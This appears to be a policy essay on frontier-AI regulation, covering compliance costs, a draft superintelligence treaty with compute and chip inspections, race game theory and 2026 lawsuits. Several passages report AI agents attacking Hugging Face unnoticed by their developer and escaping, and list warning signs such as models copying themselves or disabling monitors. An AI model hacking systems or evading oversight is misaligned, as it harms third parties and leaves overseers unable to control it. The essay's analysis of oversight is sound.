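Compliance costs burden small firms most because many of these costs are fixed. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Renda and colleagues estimated that a maker of high-risk AI would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up a quality management system. The higher figure is about 17% of annual revenue for a firm that takes in €2 million a year, and less than 0.02% for one that takes in €2 billion.

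The best evidence on entry comes from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that about a third left after the law took effect, while the arrival of new ones fell by half. They estimated that users lost about a third of the benefit they had got from apps. In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), Jia, Jin and Wagman found that technology firms in the EU had about 18% fewer venture deals a week than if they had followed the American trend.

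Firms may also hold back to stay below a threshold. French companies face many extra labour rules once they have 50 employees. The economists Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen found that companies just below that size were noticeably less likely to innovate, and estimated that the rules reduced economy-wide innovation by about 5%. AI developers could similarly respond to a computing threshold by stopping at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations. That would be a loss if the larger model had been harmless, but supporters of the threshold want developers to hold back if the model would have been dangerous.

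Medical regulation more closely resembles the licensing system that Sanders and Casar propose. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs a year fell by more than half after Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Critics replied that the decline had begun earlier and had also occurred in other countries. In a 2017 study of medical devices, Ariel Stern found that the first company to seek approval for a new type of device waited about seven months longer than later applicants. Most of the extra delay seemed to come from uncertainty about what an application should contain rather than from the novelty of the technology. An AI regulator could therefore save developers time by publishing clear standards early.

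These studies provide little evidence about frontier AI. Thousands of small firms make apps, but only a few very large companies train the most capable models, and a compliance team costs them little. A hundred specialists at €300,000 a year each would cost Heron's maker 0.15% of its turnover. The studies also count apps, deals and drugs, so they measure what a rule prevented people from making but not the harm it prevented. Researchers can add an estimate of injuries avoided for an ordinary product, but they have no data for a similar estimate about a catastrophe that has never happened. They also can't learn much from the AI Act yet, because the Commission could not enforce the Act's requirements for the largest models until August 2026.

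A pause would clearly sacrifice far more benefits than the EU's duties would. If Heron would have brought a new medicine forward by two years, a two-year pause removes the entire gain. The loss would be smaller if developers elsewhere carried on, because patients could use their models instead, but the pause would then also remove less of the danger. Supporters of the bill therefore can't argue both that a national pause would sacrifice little because foreign developers will supply the benefits, and that it would be effective because nobody will build the dangerous systems.

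### Safeguards as an aid to growth

A committee of British legislators thinks regulation can help the economy. In *Guardrails for Growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Select Committee calls for an AI safety law in the next parliamentary session, according to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers. The committee uses OECD productivity estimates to calculate that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It argues that firms, especially small ones, will adopt AI more readily if they trust the safeguards.

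A market can fail when buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones. Suppose half the AI tools on sale would make a small firm £100,000 and the other half would lose it £60,000. A tool chosen at random is worth £20,000 on average, so the firm will not pay £30,000 for one. If a reliable inspector identifies the good tools, the firm can buy one at that price and gain £70,000 overall, and the tool's maker gains a customer.

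This argument is sound if the inspector's tests work. The £400 billion is an estimate of what AI could add, so it doesn't show that safeguards would produce that amount. Some firms will adopt AI without any new law, and slow or clumsy rules would discourage others. The argument applies best to tools whose failures a buyer would notice. A customer who wants reliable software has no particular reason to pay extra for a lower chance of human extinction, because nearly all the benefit goes to other people.

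The committee bases its proposals not only on growth but also on ten weaknesses it lists in British safeguards, including poor controls on testing and internal use, no duty to report incidents and near misses, and weak protection for whistleblowers. It wants a new regulator with legal powers to demand independent checks, pause high-risk training and block releases. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, would supply evidence but remain separate. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, because Parliament can hold them to account.

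That would be a restriction in the sense defined earlier, and it would fill the gap in the EU's law by covering systems that companies are still developing. It would also have given someone the power to stop a test like the one in July. But a regulator might not have known enough to use that power, since OpenAI's own staff did not know that an attack was under way.

### Political abuse of the power to stop models

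A government can use the power to stop dangerous models against models it dislikes. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that a president could use safety powers to punish a company or censor what its models write. It argues the White House's treatment of Anthropic shows this danger is real. People use models to write political speeches and plan research, so an official who shuts one down also interferes with free expression.

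The Cato Institute does not oppose all such government power, but it wants an objective threshold for using it. It mentions the threshold in the bill Anthropic drafted in October, which covered serious injury or death to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The government would have to prove its case to a judge, with a faster procedure for emergencies. This reverses the burden of proof in the Statement on Superintelligence.

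The objection is strongest against the department that Sanders and Casar propose. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, a conservative opinion piece, warns that a cabinet-level agency would decide which systems may proceed. The president can fire a cabinet secretary at any time, and the secretary could grant charters to friendly companies and refuse them to critics. An independent commission would be somewhat safer but would not remove the risk, since Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in June 2025.

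A strict ban can leave less room for favouritism than a licensing system. If nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations, for example, the president has no permits to hand out, and a company that breaks the rule can't claim officials singled it out. Officials would more likely abuse exemptions, such as one for military projects. A government that banned superintelligence for everyone else while secretly building it would remove its rivals as well as the danger of a race.

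This possibility matters for future generations as well as for companies, because a government with sole control of very powerful AI might make itself impossible to remove, and people born later would have no way to undo that. The Delphi panel thought centralised power was almost as likely as dangerous capabilities to cause a catastrophe, so protecting later generations requires guarding against both.

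Even so, requiring an agency to get a judge's approval before acting would be too slow. The July attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, and a more capable group of agents might do its damage in hours. A law could let the agency stop a model immediately for, say, 72 hours, and require a judge's approval for anything longer. A company shut down for political reasons would then lose three days of business, which is a serious loss, but a court could order the government to repay it.

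A threshold of 50 casualties raises a harder problem, because officials who have to wait until a model has caused that much harm will be too late to prevent anything irreversible. If they only have to show that it might, they still have to judge probabilities that experts dispute, and a president could exploit the disagreement. Legislators can narrow the judgment by naming warning signs, such as a model copying itself to outside computers or disabling its monitors. A judge could check whether those things had happened without deciding how likely a catastrophe was.

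## A draft treaty against superintelligence

An American ban would leave Chinese developers free to continue, so Sanders and Casar also want an international agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a draft that November in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The draft describes how governments could carry out the ban proposed in the Statement on Superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped AI from becoming more capable, potentially for decades, while people kept using existing models.

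The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so the coalition would treat any unauthorised training run above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

### Limits on training

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer shows its code and data, uses only approved methods and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
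| Over 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Over 10²³, for further training of a finished model | Prohibited |

The treaty would prohibit training runs above a tenth of the compute threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill and the EU's AI Act, so even DeepSeek's V3 would have been illegal to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because they expect training methods to improve before any such treaty takes effect.

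People could keep using the 50 to 100 models that had already passed 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. A university could fine-tune Llama 3.1, something the American pause would forbid. By the formula in the previous section, it could train the model on about 4 billion tokens of new text without permission and on about 40 billion with the inspectors' approval. The coalition's technical staff could also make exceptions, for example for medical technology and self-driving cars.

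### Chips and inspectors

To enforce these limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a cluster too small to register could do little forbidden training. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ in under three hours.

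The treaty text gives each country 120 days to register its clusters, but an appendix allows up to two years for the smallest. The slower timetable is more realistic because small clusters are harder to find. Intelligence agencies can probably detect a data centre with 10,000 chips from its size, heat and power supply, but a hundred chips fit in an ordinary room. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and the coalition could cap yearly production.

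A register does not show what the chips are doing, so inspectors would install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to check whether the results match. They could also slow down the connections between chips. Training currently needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so chips with slow connections could answer users' questions but not train a large model.

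A member that suspected a hidden cluster could ask for a challenge inspection, and if the coalition's executive council approved, the accused country would have to open the site within 24 hours. The council's only initial members are the United States and China, and it acts by consensus, so each could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. A rule that no country may vote on inspections of itself would remove this flaw. Scher and colleagues' treaty would also rely on each country's own satellites and spies, and on whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum.

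### Limits on research

Developers could get around a limit on computing by finding better ways to train models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations now would take 10²² in a little over four years. Anyone with 16 chips could then train it in a week, without supervision.

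The draft therefore restricts research on better general-purpose training methods, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited part of this work. Scientists could still develop AI for particular tasks, such as diagnosing diseases or discovering drugs. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps a few hundred of them are critical.

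Joy also proposed giving up some kinds of knowledge, though he never defined them this precisely. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Their closest precedent is American nuclear law, which since 1946 has treated information about making atomic weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen thought of it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates freedom of speech. It might have done so after the government sued in 1979 to stop a magazine from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case.

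### Countries outside the treaty

Members would not normally sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the coalition. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage its computers and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Any member could act on credible evidence, and the council would review the attack afterwards. Members would also agree not to treat a justified attack on their own territory as aggression.

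A treaty cannot bind a country that hasn't signed it, so that country could regard a strike on its data centre as an act of war. If the country were a nuclear power such as Russia, the strike might start a nuclear war. Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat openly makes members less likely to have to carry it out. That is plausible for a small country without nuclear weapons, but less so for Russia, which could threaten to retaliate.

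### Ending the ban, and its costs

The agreement has no end date. A country could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to give up or disable its registered chips and its chip-making equipment. Members could still attack it later if it tried to build superintelligence.

The treaty text contains no conditions for lifting the ban. In the accompanying report, Scher and colleagues suggest that:

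- researchers should have a record, over several years, of solving alignment problems;
- experts should agree that the methods would work on superintelligence;
- governments should have strong controls against misuse;
- a single, globally monitored project should do the development.

They concede that the world would lose useful AI capabilities and the United States would lose its lead. Companies and investors would lose money, inspections might leak secrets, and governments might abuse their new powers. They think these drawbacks are justified because a 10% chance of extinction, which they say many experts consider realistic, is unacceptable. But they don't quantify the drawbacks, so a reader who thinks the risk is 1% can't tell whether the treaty would still be worthwhile.

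### A model of the race

Critics often say that states cannot stop racing, because each would gain by continuing while the other paused. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to test this claim. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement.

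In the model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. Racing improves a state's chance of being first to superintelligence, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both. If a pausing state wins, there is no such risk. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs C. If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when

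C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1.

Here q is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and σ measures how uncertain the race is. If the rival races, C has to be higher before pausing is the better choice. The next table applies both of the paper's formulas to evenly matched states.

| Assumptions | C at which a state pauses if its rival pauses | C at which it pauses even if its rival races |
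|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all (W = 1), σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage (W = 0.7), σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if the harm from a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times the benefit of a safe win, and both pause if it would be more than 8.9 times the benefit. Between those values, each state wants to do whatever its rival does, so the outcome depends on trust.

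Another problem is that in an uneven race, the weaker side keeps racing longer than the leader. With the assumptions in the first row, a leader with a 90% chance of winning pauses once C is about 1, even if its rival races. The rival has less to lose by taking risks, so it keeps racing against a paused leader until C reaches about 3.7.

So a moratorium can be in both states' interest if they fear a catastrophe enough. But "pausing" in this model means proceeding with maximum safety. A state that pauses can still win, and one of the two states always wins. The result supports a careful slowdown better than it supports MIRI's treaty, under which nobody would have superintelligence for decades. Roussel and colleagues also treat each state as a single rational actor, though they acknowledge that a president may care more about the next election. They expect a third competitor would make pausing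 harder to sustain.

They argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite opinion polls, the 2023 open letter and Biden's executive order on AI safety. But Trump has since revoked that order, so the trend they describe has at least partly reversed in Washington.

### A simpler illustration

A simple example with invented numbers shows why trust matters. Suppose a state that builds superintelligence alone gains W = 100 if all goes well, and loses L = 900 in a catastrophe, which has probability p. If its rival abstains, building brings an average of (1 − p)W − pL, while abstaining brings nothing. The state should therefore abstain when

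p > W/(W + L) = 100/1,000 = 10%.

Now suppose p is 20%. If both states build, each has an equal chance of winning, and the total risk stays at 20%. These are the average results for the first state:

| | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State abstains | 0 | −180 |
| State builds | −100 | −140 |

If the rival builds anyway, abstaining does nothing to prevent a catastrophe and gives up the chance of winning. The state is then better off building too, unless a second builder would raise the total risk above about 24%.

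The greater the risk p, the less the state needs to trust its rival before it should abstain. When p is 20%, it should abstain if it thinks there is at least a 29% chance that its rival will too. When p is 12%, it needs to be at least 69% confident. Inspections can provide that confidence, so they matter most when a state thinks the risk is only slightly above its 10% threshold. If it thinks the risk is below 10%, it will build however much it trusts its rival, so inspections won't change its decision.

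The threshold also depends on whose losses count. A government that cared about future generations might put L at 99,900, which would lower the threshold to 0.1%. Two governments with the same estimate of the risk could disagree about a treaty because one gives more weight to future generations.

### What inspectors can see and count

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
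| Scarce ingredient | Enriched uranium or plutonium | None, once someone has the organism | Advanced chips |
| Visible from outside | Missile silos, reactors, large enrichment plants | Very little | Large data centres and their power lines |
| Countable | Missiles, bombers and nuclear material | Almost nothing, since organisms multiply | Chips, but not copies of a model or ideas for training one |

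Nuclear treaties work best when they limit things that inspectors can count. The 1991 START I treaty, for example, limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers each, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in its first few years. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities and uses about 1,400 surveillance cameras. Biological weapons inspectors would have a much harder job, because someone can grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample with equipment that vaccine makers also use.

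Training a frontier model is closer to the nuclear case. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI points out in the online magazine Persuasion that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Researchers have also used free satellite images to track the construction of a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

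But a finished model is more like a germ, because it is easy to copy. Chips can also do both permitted and forbidden work. Inspectors have the same problem at a uranium enrichment plant, which can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so they have to monitor what the plant does as well as where it is.

Miotti is encouraged that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But a superintelligence treaty would have to stop anyone from building the technology, and the nuclear record is worse by that standard. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. The world has survived these four extra nuclear powers, but Scher and colleagues think even one uncontrolled superintelligence would be too many.

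They also say that their precedents show that such measures are feasible, but not that the measures will succeed. One precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the great powers scrapped dozens of warships. Japan withdrew from the treaty in the 1930s and began building bigger warships.

### Cheating and cheaper training

Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and they are unsure whether intelligence agencies could find a cluster of 1,000. Such a cluster would exceed the 10²⁴-operation limit in 12 days, but it would need about 30 years to perform the roughly 10²⁷ operations used to train today's largest models. Small-scale cheating is therefore a serious danger mainly if training keeps getting more efficient.

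The research limits are meant to prevent that, but they would probably slow progress without stopping it. If they cut the yearly improvement from a factor of three to 1.5, training would become a hundred times cheaper in about 11 years instead of four. The coalition could lower its limits in response, but it might eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this would be possible and do not think it would be morally desirable. The treaty might therefore delay superintelligence by a decade or two, less than the longest ban they think could be necessary.

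They also wrote the draft when AI models could do little AI research on their own. They warned that if a model could automate much of this research, governments would have to control how people used existing models as well as how they trained new ones. Amodei says AI is now helping to build its successors, so a treaty signed today would probably need these more invasive controls.

### Authoritarian states and surveillance

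James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted by Roussel and colleagues). This is a strong objection to an American pause, since Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up after only six months, but it is weaker against a treaty that binds both countries.

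The treaty might still favour closed societies, because secrets are harder to keep in open ones. An American engineer who discovered a forbidden project could call a journalist, but a Chinese engineer would risk much more by doing so, and an offer of asylum helps only someone who can leave the country. The United States would therefore have good reason to insist on physical inspections rather than depend on whistleblowers.

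The treaty could also make democracies more authoritarian. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse the power to centralise chips and track researchers. They reply that without a treaty, one to ten people might control superintelligence, which would be a far greater concentration of power. That is persuasive if superintelligence is near. If it is decades away, as Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI suggests, researchers would live under surveillance for years to prevent something still far off. Most other people would notice little, since very few own more than 16 of these chips.

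### A ban that outlasts its reasons

Only the executive council could amend the treaty. Both the United States and China would have to agree, and the rest of the world would have no vote. Either country could therefore keep the ban in place even after scientists were satisfied that superintelligence was safe, perhaps because it expected the other to win once development resumed.

Scher and colleagues answer that nobody knows how difficult alignment is, so governments should prepare for a long halt and shorten it if they later think that is acceptable. They propose a review conference every three years, but any one council member could block it from ending the ban.

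An expiry date would solve this problem, but each side could spend the last years of the ban preparing to race. Bostrom worries about an explosive advance after a ban ends, and the draft reduces that danger by restricting research on both chips and training methods. It would be better to write the conditions for lifting the ban into the treaty, though someone would still have to judge whether researchers had met them.

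### What Washington and Beijing want

As of early December 2026, the US government opposes any such treaty. In a speech on 19 November, Trump rejected global regulation of AI in general, and he wants to keep the American lead. China's position is less clear. The news site Arab48 reported in September that Beijing had stressed the importance of human oversight of advanced systems, which falls well short of promising to stop building them.

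After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington in September, the White House announced that the two governments had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet again by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The dialogue is about AI in general, despite its name, and the Chinese statement, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it a dialogue on AI.

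Scher and colleagues list AI hotlines between the US and Chinese governments among the measures to take before a treaty. According to Arab48, the White House did not say which agencies would run the new channel for AI incidents or which incidents they would have to report. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

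## The 2026 lawsuit to stop frontier AI development

Four American nonprofits have asked a California state court to stop frontier AI development, with no treaty in prospect and the Sanders-Casar bill still in committee. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November 2026.

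According to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, the plaintiffs want an order that would immediately stop each company from developing or deploying AI more capable than its best current model. Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks* reports that the order would also prohibit work on systems that keep improving themselves without human oversight. People could still use existing chatbots. Phil Aroneanu, who runs the Irreplaceable Education Fund, wants the freeze to last until the technology is under control and Americans have a say in its future. His two conditions are close to those in the Statement on Superintelligence.

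A judge would have to decide whether a model is "more capable" than its predecessor if it is better at mathematics but worse at writing software. The judge would also have to decide whether a company's "current" models include ones it hasn't released.

Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. There was no sign of a ruling by early December, so the claim that the companies broke the law remains an allegation. Some underlying facts are undisputed, since OpenAI has admitted that its agents attacked Hugging Face.

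### The legal route

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. It protects the public as well as competitors. A practice that breaks another law usually counts as unlawful, and a practice can be unfair even if it breaks no other law. A private plaintiff who wins can get an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something) or recover money the defendant took, but cannot get damages.

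The nonprofits allege that the companies violate three California public policies: developing frontier AI safely, preventing public nuisances and protecting computers from unauthorised access. They connect the first with SB 53, the state's 2025 AI safety law, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, which cites Politico. SB 53 is an awkward basis for a freeze because it requires developers to publish safety information but lets them train any model. The companies can argue that legislators considered the danger and chose disclosure. The nonprofits can answer that legislators do not necessarily approve of what they decline to ban, a distinction the California Supreme Court drew in 1999.

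A public nuisance is something that harms the health of a considerable number of people or interferes with their use of property, such as a polluted river. Some courts have applied the idea to products. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. Lead paint had already poisoned children, whereas the nonprofits rely mostly on future harm. Their most concrete claim of present harm is that hacking by AI agents forces companies and citizens to spend more on protecting their networks.

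California courts disagree about when a business practice is unfair. Some ask whether it conflicts with a policy the legislature has declared, which suits the nonprofits' case. Others weigh its harm against its benefits. Under the second test, the companies could cite medicines that AI might help discover. A judge would then have to make much the same comparison as Bostrom and Jones, without an agreed probability of catastrophe.

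### Executives' warnings as evidence

The lead-paint case depended on what the companies knew, and the nonprofits try to prove knowledge with the executives' own words. Their argument in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* runs roughly as follows:

1. The companies' leaders have publicly warned that AI could cause a catastrophe.
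2. The companies know that they do not fully understand their systems and cannot reliably control them.
3. They keep making those systems more capable anyway.
4. So they are knowingly endangering the public.

Some of the warnings are better evidence than others. Altman's remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world dates from 2015, months before OpenAI existed. The plaintiff in an earlier suit against OpenAI also quoted the remark in Today Headline's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, but conceded that Altman was probably joking. Anthropic's share-listing documents are stronger evidence. Two days before the lawsuit, the company told investors in them that an AI catastrophe might do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. Regulators can punish a company for misleading investors this way, although its lawyers also have a reason to list every danger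 they can think of.

Even a sincere warning about AI in general does not show that a company's next model is dangerous. Amodei, for instance, thinks the right choices could make the risks very small. The second step, showing that the next model is dangerous, is therefore more important than the first, and the escapes of 2026 support it better than any interview does. If the companies' first attempts to have the case dismissed fail, the nonprofits could also demand internal test results.

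Executives may become less candid if courts use their warnings against them. Zuckerberg, who expects AI to spread prosperity as earlier advances did, gave the nonprofits much less to quote than Amodei or Musk did. A judge who relied mainly on incidents and test results would give companies less reason to keep quiet.

### California's rule on autonomous AI

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). This closes part of Matthias's responsibility gap, at least regarding who has to pay. A plaintiff still has to prove that the AI caused the harm, and the developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

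The rule gives the nonprofits only limited help. It applies to harm that an AI system has allegedly caused to the plaintiff, so it has little to do with a future catastrophe. California's hacking law also applies to people who "knowingly" gain access without permission, and the plaintiff must prove that knowledge even if the rule removes a defence. A court may still ask what people at OpenAI knew during the July attack, and they seem not to have known it was happening.

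### Who can sue, and how soon

Until 2004, anyone could sue on the public's behalf under California's Unfair Competition Law. That year, voters limited private suits to people who had lost money or property because of the practice they were challenging. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to address the dangers of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. In 2023, the California Supreme Court accepted a similar claim from a doctors' association whose staff had spent at least 200 hours responding to a health insurer's policy. Time spent on the lawsuit itself did not count. The US Supreme Court took a stricter view of such claims in 2024, but its decision binds only federal courts.

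Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit founded by Tyler Whitmer, one of the lawyers in the November case, is already testing this argument in a suit it filed against OpenAI on 29 September over the Hugging Face attack. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that LASST says it has not, to its knowledge, been hacked itself, but that it had to spend time educating regulators and the public. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that Whitmer decided to sue after Hugging Face indicated that it would not. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

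LASST asks for much less than the four nonprofits do. It wants OpenAI to change its development practices and keep its agents from accessing other people's computers without permission. A judge could order OpenAI to prevent unauthorized access without deciding anything about superintelligence, because the law already forbids such access.

Lost staff time may give the four nonprofits standing to sue, but to justify a freeze on five companies they have to rely on a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Courts can act before harm occurs, though they usually require it to be highly probable. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a company to remove hazardous waste from a village site before anyone was injured, because expert witnesses thought a dangerous chemical reaction was likely. Justice Ryan added that a lower probability should be enough when the possible harm is more severe. Under his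 approach, a small chance of extinction might justify an injunction.

Other courts have been unwilling to go that far. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that could destroy the Earth. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that their fear was speculative. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a similar complaint that year, holding that even someone who alleges the destruction of the Earth must show some conceivable way for the experiment to cause it. The case against the AI companies is stronger because AI developers describe the danger themselves and their agents have already escaped, whereas physicists had reviewed the collider and found no danger.

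An immediate freeze also faces a practical obstacle. In California, a plaintiff who gets an injunction before trial normally has to post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be a mistake. The four nonprofits could hardly guarantee the losses of five of the world's largest technology companies.

### Several companies, one judge

In 1948 the California Supreme Court decided a case in which two hunters had both fired carelessly towards a third man, and one of them had hit him in the eye. He could not prove whose shot it was, so the court made each hunter prove that it wasn't his. That rule helps someone who has already suffered harm. Before an AI catastrophe, nobody knows which of the five companies would cause it, or whether a company outside the lawsuit would.

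To get an injunction, the nonprofits can try to show that each company's own practices are dangerous, without identifying in advance which company would cause harm. Suing all five together also weakens the excuse that a rival would do the same work, because the order would bind those rivals too. The excuse still applies to developers the court cannot reach, such as Chinese companies, which might overtake the frozen American models within about a year.

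The strongest objection is that one judge should not decide national policy on AI. OpenAI made this argument in the Hawaii plaintiff's federal suit, calling the regulation of AI a "political question" for Congress and the president. The plaintiff replied that Congress and the president had done nothing to regulate it. California judges also sometimes refuse to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complex questions of economic policy. A freeze would affect people all over the world, but a judge hears mainly the parties' evidence and cannot negotiate with China.

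The US Supreme Court took a similar view of judges' limits in 2011, when it refused to let states use federal nuisance law to cap emissions from power plants. But its main reason was that Congress had already given that job to the Environmental Protection Agency. Congress has given no agency the power to limit frontier AI, so the nonprofits can argue that a court would fill a gap in regulation rather than overrule anyone.

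This is a good reply if the order is narrow. A judge could require companies to monitor dangerous tests or stop agents that escape, without choosing how capable AI should become. A judge who ordered the freeze would be making that choice, which elected legislators are better placed to make.

### Florida and the eight states

State attorneys general have an easier route into court than nonprofits, since protecting residents is part of their job. Florida's James Uthmeier sued OpenAI in June for deceptive practices, negligence, failure to warn and public nuisance, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development*. On 28 September he asked a state court to temporarily bar the company from developing new models without safeguards and approval from independent third parties. He also wants to stop the company from offering ChatGPT to minors. The request was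 still pending in mid-November.

Uthmeier's office uses Altman's call for a slowdown against him. In a motion quoted in WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), it wrote that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". That overstates what Altman asked for, because he wanted the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI responded that it favours policies for all AI companies, "not just one company". The request also goes well beyond much of the original lawsuit, which concerns harm to children and misleading claims about ChatGPT's safety. A judge could address those problems through age limits and warnings, without restricting the training of new models.

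On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that the company misled users about ChatGPT's safety and created a public nuisance, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). The states want damages and penalties. In Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson points to new protections for young users. The courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

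The eight states also want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Nobody can yet ensure that, so the order would in effect prohibit developing these models until someone solved the alignment problem. Judges in eight states might disagree about what a solution requires.

### Why compensation and insurance are not enough

Liability normally deters carelessness because a company that may have to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. But a company can't pay more than it has. Legal scholars call this the judgment-proof problem.

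Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion, about Anthropic's value when it listed its shares, has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that kills ten million people. At $10 million per life, the harm comes to $100 trillion. The expected harm is 1% of that, or $1 trillion, but the most the company can expect to pay is 1% of its own value, or $15 billion. Liability therefore gives it a reason to spend only up to $15 billion on preventing the disaster, even though spending up to $1 trillion would be worthwhile. Once the harm exceeds the company's value, further harm costs its shareholders nothing. If the disaster kills everyone, the company pays nothing because nobody is left to sue.

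Insurance usually helps with large losses, because an insurer can pool many separate risks and charge careless customers more. But an AI catastrophe could hit millions of policyholders at once, and insurers have no past cases to base prices on. A law could require developers to carry insurance, but only up to an amount insurers could pay.

The United States had this problem with nuclear power. Private insurers would not cover the worst accidents, so Congress capped the industry's liability in 1957. Reactor operators together now have about $16 billion of coverage, and the public relies mainly on licensing and inspection to prevent a disaster that would cost more than that.

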